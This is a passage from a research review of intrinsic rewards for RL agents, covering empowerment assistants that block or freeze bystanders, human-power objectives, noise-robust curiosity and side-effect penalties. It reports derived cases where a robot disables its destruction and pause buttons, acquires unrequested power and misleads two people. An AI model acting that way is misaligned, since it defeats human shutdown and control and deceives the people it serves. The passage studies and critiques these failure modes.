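The experiments also depart from the formal definition of empowerment. The simulated bystander always plans a short route to its goal, so its next action is nearly fixed, and under that definition its effective empowerment would be close to zero. The experiments instead estimate empowerment by trying each possible first action, having everyone act at random for the rest of the three steps, and measuring how much the first action reveals about the bystander's final position. The estimate is therefore closer to a measure of the control available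 to the bystander than of the control it exercises.

The central theorem concerns trade-off actions, which increase the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. Suppose each such action costs the bystander at least δ bits of present and future empowerment, and the trained assistant takes them η more times than the reference assistant, with later actions counting for less. If all the other differences between the two assistants give back at most ε bits, the bystander loses out whenever

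η · δ > ε

For example, if four extra trade-off actions each lose half a bit, the total loss is 2 bits, so gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere still leave a net loss of 0.5 bits. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, because ε has to cover everything that might offset the loss. It shows where a loss would come from, but experiments are needed to find out how often one occurs.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small worlds with walls and movable boxes. They generated 400 layouts on 5-by-5 grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal, which then moved to another cell. Some assistants had a body and could move only the boxes next to them. Others had no body and could move any box at any time, and in one condition they could also freeze the bystander for three steps.

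In every layout, one assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goal, and another was trained to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts, with standard errors, in which the bystander ended up with less control than under the random assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
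|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, without a body | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant for assistants without a body (p < 0.01 in both cases) but not for those with one (p = 0.39 and 0.47). Both objectives were tested on the same layouts, so the choice of objective caused the significant difference.

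These percentages measure how often bystanders lost control, but not how much they lost. The definition also sets no minimum loss, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could leave it with slightly less control than the random assistant would in about half the layouts. The 96% is clear evidence of a systematic effect, but figures between 43% and 61% are harder to interpret without knowing how large the losses were.

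### Blocking and freezing

Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the most disempowerment. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it and failed. This happened only when the assistant was maximising the user's empowerment. An assistant with a definite goal to serve was less likely to idle there.

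An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap, then stood in the gap until the user came that way, because it had no information about the bystander's goal. This result varied considerably between training runs. When the assistant had no body, the worst cases were failures to help, in which the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the goal-inferring assistant had no reason to open it. The empowerment-maximising assistant had slightly more reason, because the corner was one more place the user could go.

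Assistants that could freeze the bystander interfered most directly, freezing it repeatedly when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way, and that freezing the bystander is an effective way to remove it.

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Among those that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant had no body but could move any box. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to choose one that hurts the bystander. The rate may also have fallen because an assistant without a body cannot stand in a doorway or on somebody's goal.

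The ability to freeze the bystander then made little difference to these assistants, since the further drop from 31% to 27% is smaller than either standard error. Yang and colleagues explain that the empowerment calculation already assumes a randomly moving bystander, so the assistant anticipates the movements and does not need to suppress them. But the agent with the heating dial also knew how often its housemate interfered, and it still gained by locking them out. A change in the comparison may explain part of the result. If the random assistant chooses from all its available actions, it sometimes freezes the bystander too, which gives the trained assistant a lower standard to meet.

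The study is limited as evidence on whether empowerment rewards cause disorder, because the assistant maximises the user's empowerment and its reward does not depend on its own empowerment. The goal-inferring assistant, which had no empowerment reward, did as badly or worse in every condition. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about serving one person in a shared space than about the dangers of empowerment as an objective.

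The worlds are also tiny, and crowding is hard to avoid when three agents share 25 cells. The program that generated the layouts always started the user boxed in, which gave the assistant a way to help. It also tried to keep the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so that the bystander could end up worse off than it started. The bystander followed a fixed routine and never learned to avoid the assistant, bargain with it or complain. Real people would try these things, though they might not always succeed.

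### Adding the bystander to the objective

One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts, which varied the positions of the goals and of a key needed to enter them. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts (96%), a much higher rate than in the main experiment. The set is therefore a demanding test of the remedy, but it is not representative of the other layouts.

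The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment above its level under the user-only assistant in 52% of the 106 affected layouts and had no significant effect in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. Gains over the user-only assistant do not necessarily undo all the harm, but in one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people did better under the joint objective than with a random assistant.

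The joint objective gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each could do. The joint objective also ignores how control is distributed, because it is a sum. If the user and the bystander each have 1 bit, an action that leaves the user with 3 bits and the bystander with none raises the total from 2 to 3, so the joint objective favours it.

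### Rewarding people's ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham propose a more elaborate reward in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). It gives the AI credit for the power of all the people it affects and protects those who have little. They measure a person's power by how likely the person would be to achieve each of a wide range of possible goals, rather than by how much information the person's actions carry. The AI doesn't need to know which goal the person actually has.

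The 2026 paper defines a person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over possible goals g, and C(g) is the probability of achieving g, with later success counting for less. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than gambles. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power, the same as their empowerment. Unlike empowerment, the estimate of C(g) can allow for people's mistakes.

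The earlier screens with eight buttons show the difference. The comparison treats each channel as a possible goal, ignores delay and assumes that the person always presses the best button. On the screen where each button works half the time, the person has a 9/16 chance of getting the desired channel. Under the 2025 formula, their power is log₂(8 × (9/16)²), or about 1.3 bits, compared with 0.8 bits of empowerment. On the completely random screen, empowerment is zero, but the person's power is −3 bits because the 2025 formula penalises outcomes that the person can't control.

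To combine several people's power, the 2026 paper uses

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ controls how strongly the formula protects the weakest. With ξ = 1, each person with 1 bit adds 1/2 to the sum, and a person with no power adds 1. Taking away one person's last bit therefore raises their term by 1/2, which is as much as a second person with 1 bit could ever offset, even with unlimited power. Under this formula, the action that gave the user 3 bits and the bystander none would lower P from 0 to about −0.17.

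The protection weakens as the number of people grows. With ξ still at 1, taking one person's last bit increases the AI's objective if it raises two other people from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each. The 2026 paper's formal guarantee covers trades that benefit at most 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each. Protecting one person against a gain for eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33, and the objective would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

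Of the two papers, only the 2025 one includes an experiment, a small simulation. Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and a simulated person in a grid world, where a locked door separated the person from a goal the robot did not know about. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Yang and colleagues' assistant failed to move aside for the bystander, but Heitzig and Potham's world had only one person. Their experiment therefore tests whether the measure of individual power can produce helpful behaviour, but it does not test the rule for sharing power among people.

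The remaining results are derived from simple models, and many describe behaviour that people would probably welcome. An assistant that maximises raw empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot accounts for the mistakes that long menus cause, and in one example it would stop at about 19 options. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot in the 2026 model asks for confirmation once before acting, which raises the chance of the right result from 90% to almost 99%. The robot would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, so that people can plan around it.

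In other, less reassuring derivations, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If people depend on it heavily enough, it may disable the pause button too. In one worked example in the 2025 paper, it does this when a person can achieve the equivalent of 100 goals with its help and only about one without it.

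The robot can also gain power without being rewarded for it. Heitzig and Potham imagine it opening a series of boxes full of switches, most of which only the robot can read. It gives people the switches they can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would only slow it down. If the next box opens only after someone has flipped all the leftover switches, the robot flips them, changing parts of the world that nobody asked it to change.

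The robot may even deceive people for the sake of fairness. In another example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If each knows what the other will do, one is certain to achieve their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. The robot prefers the second outcome, so it misleads them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for leaving people with false beliefs about one another, but have not tested it.

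## Tests of curiosity signals that ignore noise

A curiosity reward that ignores noise should depend only on prediction errors that more experience would remove. Researchers have tried several ways to separate these from permanent errors, and they usually test each method by adding a source of noise, such as a television, to a maze or game and checking whether the agent still explores.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

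The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, an early remedy from 2017, keeps prediction error as the reward, but its model predicts only inverse-dynamics features. These are condensed descriptions of the agent's observations that keep what reveals its last action and can leave out the rest.

This protection fails when the agent triggers the noise itself, as with the remote-controlled television in the nine-room maze. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders after adding an action that replaced the next screen with random pictures. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still describes training noise-proof features as an open problem.

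The features also work badly when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) tested the module in mazes of two, three, four and six rooms, with 50 runs for each size. The agent saw only a small area in front of it and earned a single reward for reaching the goal. The module helped in the mazes with three and four rooms, but with six it was barely better than no curiosity. Turning on the spot brings things into view that were not in the previous observation, so the model can't predict them. Turning is also one of the easiest actions to infer from two successive views, so training tends to keep this information in the features. The agents turned more and moved forward less.

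A designer can also choose by hand which features count toward novelty. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026), an agent moves among butterflies that fly at random. Its novelty counts include its own position and action and the number of butterflies left, but not the butterflies' positions. This excludes the noise, provided the designer knows in advance which features will be noisy. The experiment was easy because captured butterflies do not come back, so the noise runs out. An agent whose reward used the full observation also succeeded.

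### Random network distillation

Random network distillation rewards an agent for error in predicting a fixed function of each observation, rather than error in predicting what will happen next. The function is a target network with fixed random weights, which turns the observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent meets. Its error is small for observations like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues point out that this removes two of the four causes of prediction error they list, because the target contains no randomness and the second network can have the same design as the target, so it is capable of learning the answer.

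The method worked well for exploration. Without the game score, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. Agents that also received the score often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. This was the state of the art in 2018, but newer methods have learned the game from less experience.

The weakness is that the reward persists when new frames keep appearing, even though each frame has a definite answer. On a screen with eight channels, the second network soon learns all eight answers and the reward fades, but every frame of static is new, so there is always another answer to learn. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent of this kind became trapped in a simple grid world, although many researchers had assumed it was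 immune.

*Curiosity-Critic* isolates the cause by varying what the reward depends on in its half-noisy grid, where each picture has 200 black or white pixels. The agent spent 53% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half when the reward depended on the agent's position, compared with 1.3% when it depended on the picture.

### Disagreement and noise estimates

Another approach is to train several world models on the same experience and reward the agent where their predictions differ. The predictions differ in places that appear rarely in that experience. For a coin toss recorded as 0 or 1, every model eventually predicts 0.5, so the reward disappears even though every prediction is wrong. Training several models takes more computing power, and noise can delay the convergence of their predictions for a long time. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that such ensembles coped with noise in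 the grid world but not reliably elsewhere.

Their own method needs only one network with two outputs. One output is a prediction μ of the next observation, and the other is an estimate σ² of how much the real observation will vary around it. For a single pixel s′ the reward is

r = (s′ − μ)² − η σ²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. Training minimises

(s′ − μ)² / σ² + λ log σ²

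A higher σ² reduces an error's contribution to the first term but increases the second, so it lowers their sum only where the errors stay large. For example, if a light is on or off at random, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. With λ = 1 the best σ² is also 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is zero.

In the grid world, one action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. This noise made an agent rewarded for plain prediction error explore far fewer states, but it hardly affected the agent whose reward included the subtraction.

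However, the subtraction is not exact. The σ² that minimises the training formula is the average squared error divided by λ, whatever the cause of the error, so a pattern the network has yet to learn can look like noise. The choice of η also changes what the reward encourages. Mavor-Parker and colleagues set it to 2 in an early version of the Mario and Space Invaders tests. The flashing light would then earn −0.25 per step, which would give the agent a reason to avoid noise rather than just ignore it. They also warn that noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, a serious drawback for an agent meant to explore.

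### A memory for surprises

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding an agent for surprises that differ from its earlier ones. An existing curiosity method supplies each surprise as the full list of differences between prediction and reality. A memory of the last 128 surprises in the current episode is used to reconstruct the new one. A second network, trained on all episodes, then reproduces both the surprise and its reconstruction, and the network's error is the reward. Familiar surprises are easy to reproduce, so they earn little reward. Static has no pattern to remember, but the network can learn to copy its input, which also keeps the error small.

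Le and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze where the agent carried the television with it and could watch fresh static at any time. The agent scored 1 point for finding a red box. Random network distillation with the memory averaged about 0.9 points, roughly 25% more than without it. An agent with no curiosity averaged 0.85, and neither random network distillation alone nor an ensemble beat that score. The memory made the agent watch television less often, but the reward was still highest for static when the researchers compared seven moments in an episode.

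Le and colleagues also tested agents in a small maze where stepping in lava kills the agent. Agents without curiosity scored 78 out of 100. Four kinds of curiosity reward lowered the score to between 25 and 56, which the researchers attribute to the appeal of dangerous states that are hard to predict. Adding the memory raised all four scores to between 70 and 85, but only one beat the agent without curiosity. The memory was more useful where rewards are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge, it raised the average score of random network distillation from 2,475 to 5,187 after 50 million frames.

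### Learning Progress Monitoring

The most thorough recent test is of Learning Progress Monitoring, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced in September 2025. The method is an attempt to make Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement practical for agents that see images.

The paper first defines the noisy-TV problem formally. After action a leads to state s′, the agent observes

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where g is the part that the new state and the action determine, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the environment works. As ε grows, it dominates what the agent sees, and rewards for novelty or prediction error increasingly follow the noise. This definition fits a television well. It fits Bank Heist less well, because the random positions of the banks there are part of the state and affect what the player can do next.

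The method uses two networks. The first is a world model that predicts the next observation. The second predicts how large the world model's error was before its latest update. The reward is

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

where the error is the mean squared error. The agent stores its recent errors in a short queue, typically of about 100 entries. At regular intervals, both networks update: the world model learns from the agent's observations, and the error model learns from the queue. If the expected error was 0.4 and the updated model's error is 0.1, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4 in natural logarithms. On static the error is about the same before and after an update, so the reward averages roughly zero. Because of the logarithm, halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one.

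A simpler curiosity reward compares the model's error on an observation before and after training on it. *Curiosity-Critic* tested a reward of this type and found that the agent learned a worse world model than an agent that moved at random. This is partly because training on a picture reduces the error on that picture, even if it is static that will never appear again. Learning Progress Monitoring avoids this problem by testing the updated model on new observations and comparing the result with an average.

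*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also proves a link with information gain (IG). If the noise is independent and bell-shaped, and the fit to the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error, then

r ≥ IG / c

for a positive constant c. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality only sets a minimum. One experience could yield less information than another and still earn more. A second theorem, which is meant to prove that the averaging is necessary, relies on an old model that fits the data better than the new one. That is impossible if the new model is the best fit available, which is what the researchers say they aim for in practice. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

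The first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With Mavor-Parker and colleagues' subtraction, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds during that time. A third method, EDT, which rewards states that seem many steps away from those the agent remembers, continued to give higher rewards for the random digits.

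In the second experiment, agents explored a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. One version of the maze had no noise, another had a wall of flickering pixels, and a third replaced the view with a random photograph when the agent stood idle. Over ten runs, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents using any other method. The paper says they also did best without noise, but its reported averages show EDT slightly ahead in that version, with 1,276 places against a calculated 1,269 or so for Learning Progress Monitoring. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring therefore visited more places with noise than without it. Noise is unlikely to help exploration, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

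The clearest comparison used MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The researchers gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced its position and speed with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds the agents covered, averaged over five runs. The EME method rewards the distance between successive states.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
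|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise-estimate subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Four of the other methods covered more ground when there was no noise, so robustness involved a trade-off. With noise, the lead over ensembles is only six percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The lead over inverse-dynamics features is far too large to be chance, which confirms that these features offer little protection when the agent controls the noise. The poor result for noise-estimate subtraction is harder to interpret, because poor tuning may partly explain it. The method did badly even without noise, and Mavor-Parker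 and colleagues had needed different settings for different environments.

In Atari games, the researchers added idle actions that replaced the screen with a photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring achieved the highest score in four of six comparisons. In Space Invaders, noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while EME, the best method without noise, lost its entire score. Noise lowered Learning Progress Monitoring's score by 4.7% in Up'n Down and slightly raised it in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, Learning Progress Monitoring scored points within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

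### Two rivals from 2026

*Curiosity-Critic* (April 2026) also adds a second network that predicts errors, but uses it differently. This network, the critic, estimates the error that will remain once the world model has learned all it can, and the reward is

r = current error − estimated final error

Learning Progress Monitoring rewards improvement the model has just made, whereas the critic rewards improvement still to come. The critic can therefore draw the agent to a place before the agent has made any progress there. The estimated final error also includes anything the model cannot learn, so an agent with a weak model would eventually stop being drawn to a screen showing the digits of π.

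The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard each picture is to predict. In the noisy half of the grid, the best guess for every pixel is 0.5, so the remaining error is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The critic's estimate came within 5% of this after 400 of the 35,000 steps. The table shows the world model's final error in the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent there late in training.

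| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation (position) | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Random network distillation (picture) | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Critic with a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic with a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
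| Critic that knows the true noise | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Random movement does well here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. It would be much less effective in a real maze. The researchers have not yet tried the critic in games or 3D worlds.

Blad and colleagues (May 2026) measure learning by how training examples move the model's parameters, not by changes in its error. Noise pushes the parameters in a different direction each time, so its effects tend to cancel out, while a learnable pattern keeps pushing them the same way. The reward is large when the latest example pushes the parameters that recent examples have been moving consistently.

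They tested the new reward on an agent that chose among four groups of images whose labels were 0%, 50%, 67% or 75% noise. A prediction-error agent chose the noisiest group far too often, while the new reward led to nearly equal use of all four. The agent with the new reward still spent about a quarter of its time on the noisiest group, so it ignored the noise rather than avoiding it. In the six-room maze, the agent with the new reward still reached the goal. The method depends on noise cancelling out within its averaging period, so it might reward slowly drifting noise as if it were learnable.

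Neither of these alternatives has been compared directly with Learning Progress Monitoring. Blad and colleagues expect Learning Progress Monitoring could also help in their mazes, but they left it out because its second network would have made the comparison less direct. There is good evidence that agents using any of the three methods are less attracted to noise than agents rewarded for plain prediction error, but there is no evidence for ranking the three.

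### What the scores measure

Most of these experiments measure how much of a world the agent covers or how many points it earns, which only indirectly shows whether it seeks noise. In *Curiosity-Critic*, the agent whose critic used a lookup table spent 68% of its late steps among the noise, more than an agent moving at random, yet it learned the second-best world model among methods without access to the true noise. The agent rewarded by visit counts spent less time among the noise than either and learned much less. A good score for learning is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped seeking randomness, and the time it spends among noise is better evidence.

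An agent can also reach many different states without learning how its environment works. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The machine also has a display that shows digits and random colours when the agent presses buttons. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between keeping the display and losing it to learn whether the alarm will ever ring. The agent already knows how the display works, but a reward for surprise always favours keeping it, and so does a reward for rarely seen symbols if the agent runs for at least 64 steps. Empowerment also favours keeping the display, because the agent can choose the digit.

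Some versions of information gain can favour a policy that gathers less evidence than the agent could have gathered, so removing the attraction of noise does not guarantee that an agent will explore well. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total of information gain does not have this flaw when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each some chance of being the real one.

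The tests are even weaker as evidence about damage, because the added noise in most of them changes only what the agent sees. The noisy control in MountainCar freezes the car, and the noisy actions in the Atari games have no other effect. An agent that stops using these controls or actions produces less randomness, but it was not disturbing anything before. The lava mazes come closest to measuring harm, but only the agent is at risk in them.

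A reward that ignores noise might even make disturbance relatively more attractive, because static would no longer distract the agent from experiments it can learn from, including destructive ones such as dropping vases.

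## Tests of rewards for order, limits on side effects and human judgement

A curiosity reward that ignores noise still gives an agent no reason to leave things as they are. Other remedies reward order, penalize side effects, forbid certain kinds of damage or rely on people's judgement about what is worth exploring. Researchers often developed these methods for another purpose, such as getting an agent to play a game without seeing the score, so few of the experiments measured disorder itself.

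### Rewarding familiar states

People build houses partly to keep the weather from surprising them. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tried giving artificial agents a similar motive. SMiRL, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", uses the reward

r = log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the agent's estimate, based only on the current episode, of how likely it is to be in state s. If a light has been on for nine of the last ten steps, a step with the light on earns about −0.15 bits and a step with it off earns about −3.3. Despite the method's name, the agent loses nothing for failing to predict the result of an action. Its reward is the novelty reward with the sign reversed and the memory cut to one episode.

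Berseth and colleagues chose test worlds that become disordered on their own. In Tetris, for example, falling blocks fill the board unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, about as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. In two levels of the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

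The researchers also trained agents in these worlds with two curiosity rewards, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation. In Tetris, these agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse as training went on. The curious humanoids jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, which gave them a greater variety of falls. These results are fairly direct evidence that a novelty reward can lead to disorderly behaviour, although the agents endangered only themselves.

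The entropy estimates for Tetris suggest that scores fell mostly because the random network distillation agent failed to prevent disorder that the falling blocks would have caused anyway. The states it visited had an entropy only 1.5 ± 2.7 above that of random play, while SMiRL's was 11.9 ± 2.1 below it.

In a quiet world, a SMiRL agent can do best by doing nothing, because if nothing ever changes, p(s) is 1 and the reward is zero, its highest possible value. Researchers call this the dark room problem. The problem can also stop the agent from finding a better kind of order. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and it could escape only through doors that moved between episodes. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the safe room behind the doors. With a bonus based on visit counts, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on so that it faced much less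 later.

Novelty and familiarity can work together in this way because the agent measures novelty over its whole training and familiarity within one episode. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's walking on the treadmill, but it did not improve results on the cliff or the pedestal, where SMiRL had already found a good policy.

A designer can influence which kind of order the agent creates. When Berseth and colleagues started the agent's estimate in Tetris with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged the blocks in a similar pattern. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a more practical use. In a simulated energy-use task, energy use was steadier with the SMiRL reward added to the task reward at a weight of 0.12 than with the task reward alone.

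### Alternating between order and surprise

In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid both the noisy-television and dark-room problems. Two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy gets more reward for familiar observations, as in SMiRL. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of what Control gets on its next turn, so Explore gains little by leading the agent to a television that Control can walk away from.

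The reason this works is clearest in a simple kind of world where every observation reveals which state the agent is in, but each state can produce many different observations. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

H(O) = E[H(O | S)] + H(S)

The first part is the average noise within a state, and the second is the variety of states the agent visits. An agent that maximises the total divides its time in proportion to 2ʰ, where h is a state's noise in bits. If it can divide its time freely among four rooms, three silent and one with a screen showing 3 bits of noise, it will spend 8/11 of its time, about 73%, in the noisy room. If the screen shows 10 bits of noise, the share is 99.7%.

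If Control can always reach a quiet state, the noise stays constant and Explore can increase only H(S). Fickinger and colleagues prove that the agent then gets within T steps of every state, if it can reach one of the quietest states from any state in exactly T steps. The guarantee would not hold in a building with noisy rooms that have no exit.

The method was tested in grid worlds with four rooms, some empty and others full of lights that changed colour at random. An agent trained with it visited all four rooms over the course of training. The lights distracted an agent trained with random network distillation, while a SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall.

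In a smaller world with one noisy room and one dark room, the two policies learned to counter each other. Control first learned to walk to the dark room. Explore then learned to return to the noisy room and stop as far from the door as it could, so that Control would run out of time. Control responded by shutting the door to the dark room before its first turn ended. In another world, both the SMiRL agent and the new agent learned to flip a switch that stopped the lights from changing, but the random network distillation agent never did.

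These are good demonstrations that a reward for order can lead an agent to remove randomness from its surroundings. The performance figures are a less reliable guide to typical results because the researchers ran each method six times and compared only the best three runs.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use a single policy and let the agent choose at the start of each episode whether to seek surprise or avoid it. To judge the choice, they compare the entropy H of the states it visited with the entropy H_rand from random behaviour:

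f = |H − H_rand| / H_rand

The agent learns to prefer the choice with the higher f. In a still maze, it chose to seek surprise and found the goal, while an agent that always avoided surprise stayed in place. In Tetris, it chose to avoid surprise and consistently survived all 200 steps.

Because f measures only the size of the difference, not its direction, the method does not reward order over disorder. Suppose random behaviour in a tidy room has an entropy of 4 bits, and the agent can lower this to 3 or raise it to 6. Tidying scores 0.25 and making a mess scores 0.5, so the agent learns to make a mess.

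Hugessen and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a game where the agent scored points for catching butterflies that moved at random. On a large map with few butterflies, the agent chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half of them. Where butterflies were very dense, even random movement caught most of them and left little entropy to remove. The agent then chose to seek surprise, avoided the butterflies and got a low score. In several simplified Atari games, including Seaquest and Space Invaders, the score had little to do with entropy.

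The butterflies also suggest a danger in rewarding order. The surprise-avoiding agent caught them because, once removed, they could no longer move unpredictably. People are unpredictable too, so the same reward could favour locking them out, as an empowerment reward did in the heating example. None of these experiments measured how much control a person or another agent had.

### Rewarding regular arrangements

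An agent can also earn a reward for patterns, whether or not it has seen them before. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, describe a scene by a list of relations between objects and reward the agent when entries in the list repeat:

r = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the list's entries that equal x, so the reward is the negative of the list's entropy. Three blocks at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line have three different distances between them, which gives a reward of −1.58 bits. At positions 0, 1 and 2, two of the distances are equal and the reward rises to −0.92 bits. Three solid blocks can share the same horizontal position only if they are stacked, in which case every horizontal distance is zero and so is the reward.

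The researchers tested the reward on a simulated robot arm with six blocks. The arm first played without a task while learning a world model. The researchers then gave it tasks and let it plan with that model, without further training. They compared the regularity reward with a curiosity reward based on ensemble disagreement, and also combined the two. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

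| Reward during play | Stack three blocks | Pick and place | Throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 40% | 90% | 49% |
| Regularity | 64% | 74% | 21% |
| Both | 75% | 90% | 32% |

During play, the arm with the disagreement reward flipped blocks more and spent less time lifting or stacking them than the arm with the combined reward. Sancaktar and colleagues explain that imperfect models disagree most about chaotic events, where a small difference at the start leads to a very different result. Disagreement is one of the signals that can reduce the attraction of static, but this result is evidence that such signals can still favour disturbing objects. Adding regularity made the arm practise building more but left it less skilled at throwing.

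Rewarding regularity alone led to another form of inactivity. The arm would make an evenly spaced line of blocks and then leave them untouched for the rest of the episode, because it could not find a plan that improved the pattern. Adding the disagreement reward gave it an incentive to continue. With both rewards, the arm moved two or more blocks at once more often than with disagreement alone, so the combined reward doesn't make it leave things alone.

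The designer also decides what counts as regular. The reward favours towers if the description ignores height, but scores a row on the table the same as a tower if height is included. A person's papers may count as irregular under either description and still be where that person wants them. The reward does not encourage the arm to preserve such an arrangement. The arm can copy a regular one, however, and with an exact model of the world it copied a three-block pyramid that stood beyond its reach in 73% of 15 attempts.

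### Charging for side effects

It is hard to list every form of damage in advance. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, instead penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward as

r_AUP = r − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where r is the task reward, n the number of other goals and ∅ the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

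Suppose there are two such goals, and knocking over a vase lowers the best result for one from 8 to 2 but doesn't affect the other. The average change is 3, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. Moving a crate that the agent can easily put back adds little to the penalty, because the agent could still achieve nearly the same results afterwards. The goals need not include anything people care about. The method relies on the idea that damage makes many different goals harder to reach.

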